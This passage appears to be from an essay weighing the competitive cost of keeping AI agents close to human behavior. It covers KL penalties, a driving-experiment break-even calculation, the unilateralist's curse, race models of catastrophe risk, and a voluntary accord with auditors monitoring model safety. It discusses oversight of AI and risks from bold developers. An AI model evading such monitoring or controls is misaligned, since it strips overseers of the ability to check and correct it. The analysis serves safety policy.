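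On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. The independent tester Artificial Analysis still ranked it first at its highest setting. But the safeguards restrict only a few dangerous subjects and leave the model free to solve other problems in unfamiliar ways. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model to approved organizations as Claude Mythos 5.2, which suggests that the safeguards hinder some legitimate work.

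Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as currently winning the AI race. This counts against the view that a reputation for caution drives customers away, but Karpf is arguing that a company in the lead shouldn't be trusted to regulate the race.

### What closeness itself costs

Nearly all of this evidence concerns caution in general. A company can pause, hire auditors or block questions about pathogens without keeping its AI close to demonstrated behavior.

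A closer example is a medical pilot in Utah, where an AI from Nolla Health has been issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since October 5, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

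If the system enforces the list, it has zero probability of prescribing a drug that isn't on it, however well that drug might score. The restriction probably also helped the company win approval. If so, it is a competitive advantage, because a system that could prescribe anything might not get into the market. But the pilot is new, and there is little room for superhuman performance in choosing an acne cream.

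Direct measurements of what closeness costs are scarce, and they come from research tasks. The driving experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues offers one rough estimate. A penalty for departing from human driving cut at-fault collisions from 2.1 to 0.7 percent of trips, but the more human-like agents took 6.4 seconds per trip instead of 3.8. If each trip earns v and each collision costs L, the cautious agent earns more per second when

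$$\frac{v-0.007L}{6.4}>\frac{v-0.021L}{3.8},$$

which means when a collision costs more than about 24 times what a trip earns. For a taxi that earns 20 dollars a trip, that is less than 500 dollars, so an operator who pays for its own collisions would choose the slower agent. This calculation leaves out the slower agents' more frequent departures from the road and their less severe collisions.

Other evidence suggests that caution is a larger disadvantage. The language model that Cohen and colleagues trained under a strong KL penalty never earned much reward. Several developers have dropped the penalty when training on problems with checkable answers, though their experiments mostly compared accuracy and did not account for any safety a stronger penalty might have added. And if Byrnes is right that a pure imitator can't keep learning on the job, its disadvantage grows the longer it works.

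A more useful experiment would give one model the same commercial job under several KL budgets and record how much it earned and how often it caused harm, which are the two inputs to the break-even calculation.

### Good enough for the job

The main reply to the competitive argument is that a cautious system only has to be good enough for a particular job. If a hospital pays the laboratory a fixed price for a standard blood test, an AI that runs the test as well as Ana for a tenth of the cost will win the contract. A rival that could invent a better test would earn nothing extra from the hospital. The cautious AI competes mainly with the technician, and running many fast copies lowers its cost further.

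This reply works for jobs where extra ability soon stops being worth paying for, such as bookkeeping, routine prescriptions or scheduling. Behaving like people can be an advantage when the job depends on cooperating with them, as it was in Diplomacy. The reply fails when the reward depends on being better than a rival. If two laboratories are looking for the same drug and the first to find it gets the patent, the laboratory with a slightly better search can take the whole reward. Financial trading, cyberattack and defense, and war are similar. AI research may be too, because a small lead helps to build the next model.

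Cautious agents could also keep nearly every job and still fail to prevent a disaster, because one bold actor may be enough to cause it. Suppose 20 developers could release a dangerous system, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 64 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the *unilateralist's curse* and warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome.

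Boldness and the ability to do great harm don't always go together. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022, *Safety Not Guaranteed*) find that if the rivalry is only moderate or the state isn't very capable, a state lagging behind in a risky technology won't use it unless it catches up. But if a reckless developer does have a powerful system, cautious systems can offer protection only if they are good enough to detect or resist it. That is a much higher standard than being good enough for blood tests, and it rises as bold systems improve.

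### Agreeing to be cautious together

If every competitor accepts the same restriction, none loses ground to the others. Anthropic's current policy includes commitments that apply only when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In September, its chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposing that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company with access like an employee's. He committed Anthropic to this alone. He then called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally for coordination with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

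Gan's model suggests that limiting research reduces risk much more when all companies do it together. When all three companies race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research stretches this period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6 percent. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down somewhat, but the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent, so the limit achieves only 27 percent of the reduction it would if all three adopted it. Gan took the 75 percent assumption from a published scenario, and the results are less dramatic when it is 25 percent.

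The main American agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September. On December 3 the White House announced dates for carrying it out. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

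The accord sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed. Audits could still lead companies to put more effort into safety. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of every company's computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The chance would fall further if the companies didn't respond by also moving more computing power into making their models more capable.

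The accord also doesn't require companies to keep models close to demonstrated behavior. Its closest commitment is to controls that ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," in the White House's wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Auditors with access to an agent and its reference model could check a stricter rule by estimating the KL divergence from a sample of the agent's actions. They would also have to judge whether the reference model was safe and whether the sampled situations resembled real use. All six signatories are American companies, so even if they all complied fully, developers elsewhere could still take the risks that the signatories avoided.
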